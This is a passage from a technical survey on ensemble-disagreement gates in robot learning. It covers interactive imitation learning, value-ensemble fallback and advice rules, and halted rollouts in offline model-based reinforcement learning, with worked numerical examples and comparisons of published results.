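They also gave no method for choosing $\chi$ and $\tau$. *CubeDAgger*, which builds on EnsembleDAgger, points out that nobody knows beforehand how far the members will differ, so a preset limit on doubt is largely a guess. It instead adds a training penalty that pushes every member to stay within the chosen limit of the expert's action on the training data, but stops them all from matching it exactly. It also replaces the switch between learner and expert with a weighted compromise among all their proposed actions, because an abrupt switch can upset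 a robot that has to keep its balance. In three simulations, the resulting policies were more robust than EnsembleDAgger's. The compromise needs the expert's action at every step, so it suits training better than situations where the expert is busy elsewhere and has to be called in.

### Familiar and still dangerous

The doubt rule depends on the assumption that unfamiliar states are dangerous and familiar ones safe. Menda and colleagues say their test domain satisfies this assumption, so their results don't show how often it holds elsewhere. They concede that it fails at what they call bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal.

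A robot might have to carry trays through a narrow doorway with half a centimeter of clearance. The demonstrations include hundreds of passes, so the ensemble members agree to within a centimeter. Their disagreement is low, but the tray still hits the frame. More demonstrations might make the policy more accurate, but they would also lower disagreement further, so the gate would not get any better at catching the remaining errors. A tight limit on the difference between the policy's and the teacher's actions would help only with a teacher present. ThriftyDAgger instead adds a separate estimate of risk.

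The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A new tablecloth may be unfamiliar to every ensemble member but make no difference to the task. The result is a false alarm, which is usually less harmful than a collision.

### When several actions are right

EnsembleDAgger also relies on the expert mostly doing the same thing in the same situation. But people often vary, passing an obstacle on either side or picking up a cube by any pair of faces. The ensemble members can then disagree because several actions would work, rather than because they haven't learned what to do.

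The outcome at such a fork depends on the kind of network. Suppose half the demonstrations steer left, at −1, and half steer right, at +1. A network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error minimizes that error by predicting the average, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Five such networks will all learn to predict roughly 0, so their disagreement is low and the gate lets them continue. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) reports this averaging in a simulated maze with two routes around a block. A single network trained to copy 100 demonstrations got stuck at the fork and failed in all 100 trials.

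Newer policies can represent both options. A diffusion policy, for example, produces a sequence of actions by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, so it can go left on one attempt and right on the next. If five such policies each choose a side at random, they all agree one time in 16. Otherwise the variance is 0.64 or 0.96, and the gate hands off control even though either side would have worked. This is a false alarm, whereas the same doubt rule misses a failure with the other kind of network.

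*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* gives some recent evidence of unnecessary calls. Its tasks each have two valid outcomes, such as placing a cup in the left or right bin. EnsembleDAgger put a human in control for 16% of timesteps in the cup task, 26% when inserting a block into one of two holes, and 27% in a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. When a watching human decided when to take over, the figures were 10%, 6% and 20%. The paper's own method needed only about 5–6% in each task. It draws ten plans from one policy, predicts their outcomes with a learned model, and requests physical help only if a vision-language model judges that none of them would complete the task. If the instruction is unclear, it asks a question, which counts as a single timestep of human effort. We can't tell from these rates how many of the ensemble's calls were false alarms, but the gap between EnsembleDAgger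 and the watching human is large in the block task.

### Comparing whole distributions

Datta and colleagues kept the ensemble but changed what its members compare. Their IIFL method uses energy-based models, which assign an energy $E(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in a state $s$. Lower energy means a better action, and the probability of choosing an action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{Z(s)},$$

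where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a fork, both good actions can have low energy. Two members that have learned this will give similar probabilities to every action, even if one happens to pick left and the other right.

The score is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It averages the log-ratio $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over actions drawn from the first member, does the same for $\ln(\pi_2/\pi_1)$ with the second, and adds the results. Computing $Z(s)$ is usually impractical because it sums over all possible actions. But $\ln Z_1(s)$ and $\ln Z_2(s)$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

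$$D_J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_2}[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)].$$

If both members give left and right a probability of 50% each, the divergence is zero, although their sampled actions differ half the time. If one gives left 90% and the other gives it 10%, the divergence is about 3.5. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues also compares probabilities instead of single actions.

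In simulation, 100 robot arms stacked cubes with help from ten programmed supervisors that used four different grasps. IIFL completed 26.7 stacks on average, compared with 7.0 for an ordinary ensemble of five policies with a variance score. A version of IIFL that assigned the supervisors to robots at random completed none, so assigning them by divergence score helped.

Datta and colleagues then had four physical arms push blocks around an obstacle, with two human supervisors. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always chose the clockwise route and the other the counterclockwise route. IIFL averaged 36.3 successes and the ordinary ensemble 7.0. The return on human effort, which divides the fleet's performance by the amount of human help, was 0.71 for IIFL and 0.13 for the ordinary ensemble. Much of this gain probably came from the type of policy rather than the gate. A single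 energy-based policy that never handed steering to people achieved 20.3 successes, nearly three times as many as the ordinary ensemble achieved with human help. IIFL also caused slightly more collisions than that single policy, 37.0 against 35.3.

The divergence score took 340 times as long to compute as the variance of an ordinary ensemble, or about a second for 100 robots, so IIFL uses only two members. In a separate check, using a policy with only one way of doing the task, the correlation between the divergence and the distance from the expert's action was 0.688 with two members and 0.804 with five. This shows that the divergence tracks error in the simple case, but doesn't test it where the task can be done in more than one way.

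### One network's loss instead of an ensemble

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, dropped the ensemble. A diffusion policy learns by adding noise to demonstrated actions and predicting how to remove it. Their gate adds noise to a plan the policy has just produced and measures the network's error in predicting how to remove it. The error should be small if the situation and the plan resemble the training data, whether the plan goes left or right. The robot calls for help when the error stays above a high percentile of the errors on the training data, usually the 99th, for one or two consecutive steps.

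They compared this with the variance of five diffusion policies in 100 simulated runs per task, and let every run finish without help. In the pushing task, the teachers were programs that tended to rotate an object in different directions. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the share of successful runs without an alarm.

| Task | Ensemble: failures detected | Ensemble: false alarms | Diff-DAgger: failures detected | Diff-DAgger: false alarms |
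|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81% | 69% | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing, one teacher | 100% | 89% | 83% | 8% |
| Pushing, two teachers | 29% | 10% | 100% | 48% |

The ensemble's balanced accuracy is between 55% and 60% in all three rows, barely better than guessing, while Diff-DAgger's is between 76% and 88%. The ensemble seems to do even worse in a fourth task, plugging in a charger, but the paper's numbers for this case can't all be right. The ensemble is reported to have judged 22% of failing runs and 27% of successful runs correctly, so its accuracy should lie between those two figures, but the paper lists it as 37%.

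With two teachers, the ensemble missed 71% of failures, although one might have expected constant false alarms. Lee and colleagues explain that the threshold came from the training data, where the two teachers' diverging plans produced high variance. This made the threshold so high that the variance rarely exceeded it, even in real trouble. The settings differed somewhat between the one-teacher and two-teacher tests, but the two-teacher test set the threshold at a lower percentile (the 90th), which by itself should have produced more alarms.

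Poor timing also seems to have made the collected data less useful. With the same number of demonstrations, policies trained with the ensemble gate did worse than plain imitation in seven of eight simulated comparisons. On the plugging task with camera images, for example, they succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 49% for plain imitation and 84% for Diff-DAgger.

Diff-DAgger still interrupted almost half of the successful runs with two teachers. Because its score also measures resemblance to the training data, it should have the same trouble with narrow doorways.

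### A stronger showing on a physical arm

Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, also used an ensemble as a baseline, and it did much better there. A robot arm had to push a cube past a line on the lower or upper shelf of a fixture, then withdraw and return home. The ensemble consisted of three separately trained policies of the same family. One controlled the arm, and the gate used the average squared distance between the three policies' proposed actions.

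The paper's own gate uses a policy that blends the outputs of five components, one for each phase of the task. Uncertainty about which component to use is normal when the arm moves from one phase to the next, so the gate ignores brief uncertainty between neighboring phases. It calls for help if the uncertainty persists or if the policy keeps going back to an earlier phase.

Each gate collected about two minutes of human corrections per shelf, and Heo and colleagues then retrained the policy and ran it 50 times on each:

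| How the corrections were chosen | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 52% | 48% |
| A human decided when to step in | 72% | 68% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 84% | 68% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

Ensemble disagreement did at least as well as the human's judgment. It trailed MoE-DAgger by ten points on the upper shelf, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance with 50 runs. Each gate collected corrections only once per shelf, so the results could also reflect luck in which corrections it collected.

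The gates differed more clearly in a separate test of timing. Heo and colleagues recorded 100 runs without any intervention, of which 65 failed, and ran each gate on the recordings. They adjusted the thresholds so that every gate raised an alarm in 30 runs, and then in 50. An alarm counted as well timed if it came in a failing run, during the phases relevant to that type of failure. With alarms in 30 runs, 63.3% of the ensemble's first alarms were well timed, compared with 83.3% of MoE-DAgger's. With alarms in 50 runs, the figures were 60.0% and 80.0%.

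The ensemble was better at identifying failing runs than these figures suggest. Of the 50 runs it flagged, 41 failed, but in 11 of those the first alarm came at the wrong moment. It gave well-timed warnings of six of the seven collisions and 14 of the 23 runs in which the arm never touched the cube, but only 10 of the 35 in which the push stopped short. As in the doorway example, a push that ends a little early may involve only familiar states. MoE-DAgger did hardly better on these runs, with well-timed warnings of 12.

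Two differences may explain why disagreement worked here but did so badly for Lee and colleagues. First, the pushing tasks follow a fixed order of phases, which probably leaves less room for equally good alternatives. Second, Heo and colleagues set the working threshold on 20 fresh runs by the policy, so that about half of them would trigger an alarm, while Lee and colleagues set theirs on the training data. The ensemble members had already learned to fit that data, so their variance on it can be far lower than in an ordinary new run. This would explain why the ensemble raised alarms in 89% of successful runs with a single teacher.

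## Experiments with value-function ensembles that fall back or ask for advice

The policy ensembles in the last section need a teacher to copy, whereas an ensemble of Q-functions learns from rewards and rates every action the agent could take. If its members disagree about the best-rated action, the system can consider the next-best one before it hands off control.

### Training several Q-functions

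Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, introduced the usual recipe. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates a Q-function. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Member $k$ then moves its estimate $Q_k(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^-(s',a'),$$

where $Q_k^-$ is a slightly older copy of the same member. Because each member learns from its own copy, rather than from a shared target, disagreement about later states spreads back to earlier ones. Say a robot knows a corridor well but has never opened the door at the end, and its members' guesses about the reward behind the door range from 2 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guesses ten steps before the door still differ by about 90% as much, provided nothing better lies elsewhere. The robot can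 still turn around there. A policy ensemble would probably see only a familiar corridor.

For Atari video games, Osband and colleagues used ten output layers, or heads, on top of shared image-processing layers. Training each head on its own random share of the experience made little difference to the scores, so they gave every head all the data, and the heads differed only in their random starting weights and separate targets. At the start of each game the agent picked one head and followed it to the end, which made it explore more consistently than occasional random moves would. It reached human scores about 30% sooner on average. They also suggested using the split of votes among the heads as a warning where a poorly understood action could be dangerous, but they didn't test using it to hand off control.

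Disagreement about future reward does not directly measure danger. The spread is small when every ensemble member predicts a crash, and it may be large when the members disagree only about whether a safe delivery will take ten minutes or twenty. A handoff rule based on value estimates therefore has to use their mean as well as their spread.

### Discarding doubtful actions

The driving rule described earlier uses both: it discards actions with too high a ratio of standard deviation to mean, then takes the best of the rest. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, tested it on a simulated car that had to cross one or two lanes of traffic. Their limit was 0.2. With invented numbers for three of the car's possible actions, the rule works like this:

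| Action | Mean Q | Standard deviation | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Discarded |
| Follow another car across | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Chosen |
| Give way | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Allowed, but rated lower |

"Go first" has the highest mean, but the car follows another car across. If an unusually fast vehicle then appears and the standard deviations rise to 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, the ratios become 0.38, 0.30 and 0.25. No action passes, so the car uses the fallback, which gives way but can brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of the usual 5.

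The ensemble had ten members with fixed random prior networks. In training, the other vehicles aimed for speeds between 8 and 12 m/s. To choose the limit, Hoel and colleagues looked at the ratio for the chosen action in 100 test episodes drawn from the same conditions. It averaged about 0.04, and 99% of the values were below 0.15, so they set the limit a little above that. The trained agent still had occasional collisions in those episodes without the rule, but none with it. In one collision, the agent braked too late, and its ratio had risen well before the crash.

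The result suggests that the members can disagree about rare events within the training conditions, not only about new ones. But the limit was chosen using the same 100 episodes that showed no collisions, and zero collisions in 100 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

To test conditions outside training, Hoel and colleagues fixed the other vehicles' speed at values between 10 and 20 m/s. The fallback rule prevented most of the collisions, and the car used the fallback in a larger share of episodes as traffic speed increased. At 20 m/s, both the ensemble and an ordinary DQN wrongly predicted that the car could cross ahead of an approaching vehicle that would have hit it. However, the ensemble members' estimates for every action differed enough to trigger the fallback in time.

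The earlier highway study reports only individual cases for unfamiliar situations, not a collision rate. In one, Hoel and colleagues put a stopped vehicle 300 meters ahead of a truck that had encountered only moving traffic. The ensemble rated keeping its speed highest, but the ratio for every action exceeded the limit of 0.02 as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-meter sensor range, and the truck braked in time. An ordinary DQN braked too late. In another case, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, about twice the truck's top speed. The ratio for changing lanes rose above 0.025, while staying in lane and braking gently scored about 0.015. The truck waited for the car to pass and then changed lanes, without using the fallback. Discarding single actions clearly helped here, though the ratios were close to the limit.

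### Means near zero and the scale of rewards

The intersection study gave a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, plus small penalties for jerky driving. If we ignore those penalties and the discount, an action's Q-value is the probability of reaching the goal minus the probability of a collision. An action with a 95% chance of reaching the goal and a 5% chance of a collision has a Q-value of 0.90, while one with chances of 55% and 45% has a Q-value of 0.10. If the members' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04 in both cases, the ratios of standard deviation to Q-value are about 0.04 and 0.40. The rule allows the first action and discards the second, although the members disagree equally about both.

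Here that happens to help, because the second action is dangerous. But some of the rule's success may come from a low mean rather than from disagreement, and the collision counts can't separate the two. In a task where zero is an ordinary total, the same division would produce false alarms. The formula fails when the mean is negative. A mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 give a ratio of −0.6, which is below any positive limit and so always passes. Taking the absolute value of the mean fixes this.

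The limit also depends on how the designer sets the rewards. The highway truck could earn up to 1 point per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its Q-values could approach 100. Its ratios were small as a result, and its limit was a tenth of the one at the intersection. In a task that never ends, adding 1 point to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy or the variance across ensemble members, but it raises every mean by 100 and so shrinks the ratio.

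Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, dropped the division and put a limit on the variance of the Q-values. That solves the problem at zero but makes the rule depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the variance by 100. Their rule also checks only the best-rated action and switches to a backup policy if that action's variance exceeds the limit. In the case of the speeding car, a rule like this would have triggered the backup, although the truck had an acceptable second choice.

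### Asking for advice while learning

Disagreement in a value ensemble can also prompt an agent to ask a teacher for the next action. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) gave a learning agent five heads, computed the variance of the heads' Q-values for each action, and averaged the variances over all actions. If the average exceeded a preset threshold and some of the advice budget remained, the agent followed the teacher. Unlike a policy that imitates its teacher, the agent still learned from rewards and could outperform the teacher.

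They compared this with no advice, advice at random moments, and "importance advising", in which the agent gets help when the teacher's Q-function shows a large gap between the best and worst actions. Importance advising requires the teacher to watch every step. The first task was a small grid with holes to avoid. The teacher was optimal, and the agent had a budget of 700 advised steps. Over 200 repetitions, the ensemble method tied with importance advising for the highest total reward and beat the other two. It stopped asking early in training with part of its budget unused, while the random and importance methods used their full budgets. In the video game Pong, where the heads estimated the value of the whole state instead of each action, the ensemble method beat all three alternatives and again used less advice. The Pong result is less secure because it rests on 20 repetitions and 60%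 confidence intervals.

All heads disagree at the start of training, so the method asks for advice early. Da Silva and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler rule that asks at every step until the budget runs out, which would also ask early. Part of the method's advantage over random timing may therefore come from asking early rather than from choosing the right states. Nuttall (2022) wrote in a master's thesis that ensemble variance is a common trigger for requesting human help, but that few researchers had compared it with other measures.

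### Disagreement about actions that don't matter

Averaging the variance over all actions can trigger a call for help even when the ensemble members agree on the best action. For example, two members might both give the first action a value of 10 and the second a value of 6, but estimate the third at −5 and −45. The average variance is about 133, so a gate would probably call for help, although both members would choose the first action.

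This problem is realistic because an agent rarely tries actions it considers bad and so has little data about them. In the stopped-vehicle case on the highway, the ratios for changing lanes were orders of magnitude larger than those for staying in lane. An average would have mostly reflected maneuvers the truck had no reason to make. The highway rule avoids this by treating each action separately.

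Counting the heads' votes for the best action ignores hopeless alternatives, but it can overstate disagreement when the top actions are nearly tied. If one head rates left at 10.0 and right at 9.9, and another rates them at 9.9 and 10.0, the vote is split even though the choice hardly matters. After watching their Atari agent play, Osband and colleagues reported that the heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones, but they gave no counts to support this impression from video. If the pattern holds, a gate based on votes would trigger requests for help mostly when help makes little difference. Requiring a large gap in value between the best and worst actions, as in importance advising, could filter out such requests. The learner could compute this gap from its own Q-functions, though those are least reliable where it needs help most.

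### Advice in longer stretches

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) used a harder task, in which a simulated car with a camera and a laser scanner had to cross intersections without traffic lights. Their network had several heads that shared one encoder, which processed the sensor data, and each head predicted a whole distribution of returns. To measure disagreement about an action, they averaged each head's worst predicted outcomes and computed the variance of those averages across the heads. They then averaged the variances over all the actions, as Da Silva and colleagues did.

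The car asked for advice when either this disagreement or a separate measure of randomness in the return exceeded a set percentile of its recent values. It then followed the expert for several steps (the commitment) and couldn't ask again for several more (the cooldown). The expert was a rule-based program that could read every vehicle's position from the simulator. After training, the car drove alone through three unseen intersections. Each percentage below is an average over three training runs with three evaluations each.

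| Commitment and cooldown | Share of training steps open to advice | Success, dense traffic | Success, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 67% | 55% |
| 1 step each | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 5 steps each | 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 5 steps each | 25% | 69% | 58% |
| 5 steps each | 75% | 64% | 47% |

Advice lasting a single step did not help the car, and too much advice made it perform worse than no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that one corrected step in the middle of a maneuver shows the learner too little of how the expert would complete it. They treat the one-step version as equivalent to the method of Da Silva and colleagues, but in the grid task that method let the teacher continue until the end of the episode, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

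The gains of five to seven points are about as large as the standard deviations between runs. More importantly, no version gave the car five-step advice at random moments, and none used disagreement as the only trigger. The results are therefore much better evidence for giving advice over longer stretches than for using ensemble disagreement to decide when to give it.

A percentile threshold doesn't depend on the reward scale, since multiplying all the scores by ten leaves their ranking the same. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares each new score with a queue of recent ones, and reports that the same queue length and percentile can be used in every environment. But because the threshold is relative to recent scores, an agent using the 90th percentile asks for advice about one time in ten even when nothing is wrong. If it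 stays in unfamiliar states for long enough, high scores become normal and it goes back to asking at about that rate.

### Stopping before a point of no return

A robot that learns by trial and error can push an object out of reach or fall off a ledge, and then a person has to reset it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the starting position. Before the robot executes an action, an ensemble of Q-functions for the reset policy estimates the action's value. If the estimate is below a limit $Q_{min}$, the reset policy takes over.

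With a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is roughly the probability of a successful reset. This is one of the few cases in which a value measures something close to safety. Eysenbach and colleagues considered three rules for combining the members' values. The optimistic rule aborts only if all values are below the limit, the realist rule if their mean is, and the pessimistic rule if any one is. Suppose five members estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.4. Only the pessimistic rule aborts. If all five estimate 0.1, all three rules abort, whereas a gate based on disagreement would let the robot continue despite the low estimates.

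All the tests were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the limit from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. An arm that pushed a puck learned as good a policy as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets, and its final policy was substantially better because the runner wasted less time stuck below the cliff.

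Using an ensemble helped, but disagreement between its members may not have been the reason. With a single Q-function, the arm failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many resets. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, reduced the resets slightly. But in the tasks with continuous movement, the three rules performed about equally well. If the spread between members were important, the pessimistic rule should have differed clearly from the realist one. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the benefit came mostly from less biased estimates in new states. The choice of rule did matter in the grid world, where the realist and pessimistic agents with high limits explored too little to solve the task.

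### Predicting collisions instead of reward

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, objected to using Q-values for safety because they combine several goals. Disagreement about a Q-value could concern a collision or merely a late arrival. They trained five networks to predict only the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible headings, and ran each network 20 times with dropout, which gave 100 predictions per heading. Their simulated vehicle chose the heading with the lowest cost,

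$$200 \times \text{variance} + 25 \times \text{mean collision probability} + 2 \times \text{time to goal}.$$

The vehicle keeps a greater distance from sources of uncertainty instead of handing off control at a threshold, which avoids an abrupt switch to a fallback. Probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so the variance for one heading can't exceed about 0.25, and the sum over all 11 headings can't exceed about 2.75.

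This sum averaged 0.36 in conditions like those in training. It rose to 0.82 when Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the other agent's observed position and speed, 1.37 when they hid its speed, 1.93 when they dropped a fifth of the observations, and 2.41, close to the maximum, when they hid its position. In three of these four cases, the vehicle had fewer collisions than a version without the variance term. With dropped observations, it had about as many, even though the variance was more than five times the normal level. Detecting high uncertainty doesn't reduce collisions if the vehicle has no better action available, or if its ordinary action was good enough.

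More worryingly, the variance barely rose when networks trained with agents that cooperate to avoid collisions met agents that didn't, the kind of pedestrian that had motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. The uncooperative agents' movements may have resembled the training data, since distant cooperative agents also move in straight lines, or dropout may have made the estimates overconfident. If the first explanation is right, no ensemble can trigger a handoff in time, because only the other agent's intention differs and the observations look familiar until it is too late.

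### Asking because of luck

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used no ensemble. Their agent asks for help when the return itself varies widely. It learns the average return $Q$ and also the average squared return $M$, and the variance is $M - Q^2$. Since the return is $R = r + \gamma R'$, where $R'$ is the return from the next state, squaring gives a target for $M$ much like the usual one for $Q$:

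$$r^2 + 2\gamma r\,Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a').$$

(The printed formula in the paper leaves out the $r$ in the middle term.)

Singi and colleagues tested their agent in a slippery grid with traps, where it moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random one. The agent asked for help beside the traps, where the variance of the return stays high even after enough practice for the members of an ensemble to agree on the value of every square. It made no calls to the expert during training, yet did about as well as an agent that had made some 70,000 while learning when to ask. In a second grid with a shortcut between traps, the other agent earned more because it had learned to head for places where the expert could help it through.

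These calls were useful because the expert's moves never slipped. A human teleoperator on the same floor would slip as often as the robot, so most of the calls would be wasted. In another test, the expert saw the whole map, while the agent saw only the 5-by-5 patch around it, so different places could look identical to the agent. That advantage is closer to what a person could offer. With about three to eight calls per episode, Singi and colleagues' method did better than the trained caller in this test.

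A fallback controller can also help when uncertainty comes from randomness, if waiting reveals more. At an intersection with a blocked view, a few seconds at the line often reveal whether another vehicle is coming, which more training can't do. Abouelazm and colleagues had their trained car brake to a stop whenever the variance of its predicted returns, rather than the disagreement between heads, exceeded the 90th percentile from a validation set. The success rate rose from 74% to 76% in dense traffic and from 61% to 67% in full traffic, even though running out of time counted as a failure.

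## Experiments with dynamics-model ensembles that stop an imagined rollout

The models in a dynamics-model ensemble each predict where an action will lead, so a system can check whether they disagree before it acts. Some researchers run this check on moving robots, and others reward an agent for seeking out disagreement, but in the best-known experiments disagreement only ends imagined rollouts. These experiments use offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behavior. The agent trains the dynamics models on this dataset, then practices in rollouts simulated by them.

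When a policy is trained to maximize reward in a learned model, it finds the model's mistakes as readily as real opportunities. For example, if the recordings of a one-legged hopping robot never show it leaning far forward, the model may wrongly predict that leaning makes it accelerate without falling. The policy will then learn to lean, which researchers call model exploitation. If the robot practiced in the real world, it would fall, and the data from the fall would correct the model, but offline training collects no new data. Ending an imagined rollout where the ensemble members disagree keeps the policy from collecting these false rewards. This protects training but does not hand off control of a running robot.

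### How MOReL halts a rollout

Kidambi and colleagues train MOReL's four dynamics models as a deep ensemble. If $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state that member $i$ predicts for action $a$ in state $s$, the disagreement score is

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert .$$

The threshold is $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this score over every recorded step. $\beta$ is tuned between zero and the value at which the threshold equals the highest score in the dataset. For the hopping robot, the penalty in the HALT state is 50 points below the lowest reward in the data.

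Here is one transition with invented numbers. The recorded steps have a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and $\beta$ is 5, so the threshold is 0.07. The robot can push off gently or hard, and each member predicts its height and forward speed:

| Member | After a gentle push | After a hard push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20, 2.00 | 1.20, 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.21, 2.02 | 1.25, 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.19, 1.99 | 1.10, 1.80 |
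| 4 | 1.20, 2.01 | 1.22, 2.05 |

Members 2 and 3 are farthest apart in both columns. Their distance is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.03^2}$, or about 0.04, for the gentle push, and the rollout continues; it is $\sqrt{0.15^2+0.30^2}$, or about 0.34, for the hard push, and the rollout halts. If the lowest recorded reward is −1, the penalty is −51. A policy that earned 3 points on each of ten steps and then pushed hard would end with −21, which is worse than earning 1 point a step where the members agree.

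### What the halt guarantees

The theory behind MOReL assumes an ideal detector. It counts a state and action as known only if the model's predicted distribution over next states is guaranteed to lie within $\alpha$ of the true one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. Let rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, let HALT pay $-R$ at every later step, and suppose rollouts start from the right distribution of states. Then for any policy $\pi$, the real return $J(\pi)$ and the return $J_p(\pi)$ in the model with halts satisfy

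$$J(\pi) \ge J_p(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

A policy therefore can't gain more than the last term by exploiting the model. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100 and the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 19,800. An error of 0.001 loosens the bound by about 20 points, and an error of 0.01 makes it nearly useless.

A cautious model can make a good policy look bad if the policy soon does something unknown. The model can undervalue a policy by a further $\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where $T$ is the step at which the policy first leaves the known region in the real world. This term is about 73 points if that happens at step 100, and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of roughly this kind.

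Agreement among four networks doesn't guarantee this, so the bound is a good reason for the design but doesn't certify any particular trained policy.

### Results with and without the halt

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots with five datasets each, mostly recorded from half-trained policies. It had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets. On one Hopper dataset, MOReL scored 3,642, compared with 2,774 for the best earlier method and 1,202 for the policy that collected the data. On HalfCheetah, it came slightly behind the best earlier method on all five datasets.

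Without halts, the same method also learned policies about as good as those of several earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. With halts, learning stayed steady, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return. However, $\beta$ and the penalty were chosen by running policies in the real simulator, which someone with only a dataset couldn't do.

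### A graded penalty instead of a halt

In the same year Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the rollout continue and lowered the reward at doubtful steps:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how much it costs. This gives a lower bound on the real return too. At each imagined step, compare the real value of the predicted next state with the real value of the true next state. The discounted sum of these differences is exactly the gap between the imagined and the real return. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as each difference, subtracting it at every step leaves a total no higher than the real return.

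With $u = 0.34$ and $\lambda = 5$, the hard push in the earlier example reduces the reward by 1.7 points instead of ending the rollout. The push may still be worthwhile if the robot then lands in a familiar state and runs faster. Yu and colleagues see it as an advantage of a graded penalty that the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The disadvantage is that a large enough imagined reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a halt removes everything after the doubtful step.

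MOPO's practical algorithm sets $u$ to the largest of the members' own noise estimates, rather than to their disagreement. The penalty is therefore small when the members confidently predict different outcomes, and MOPO's success is only weak evidence about how well disagreement works.

The published scores also don't show whether halting is better. On the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6. But Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MOReL's scores come from a newer version of the benchmark with better data. On the older version, they raised the average of a MOPO-style method to 65.2 by tuning the kind of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of the rollouts.

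### Does disagreement track the model's real errors?

Lu and colleagues also directly tested an assumption behind the other experiments. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and checked their predictions on data from other policies for the same robot. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose imagined return most exceeded their real return. They replayed those policies' imagined rollouts in the simulator. At each step, they put the simulated robot in the imagined state, took the imagined action and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

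The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared prediction error. A correlation of 1 would mean the score ranks all steps in order of their error.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
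| Standard deviation, noise and disagreement combined | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Disagreement clearly helps predict model error, but in HalfCheetah it helps less on rollouts by a policy that has found the model's mistakes, which is where it matters most. The noise estimate does almost as well, probably because these simulators are deterministic, so a high noise estimate can only mean that the ensemble member fits the data poorly there. On a task with real randomness, the two scores should differ more.

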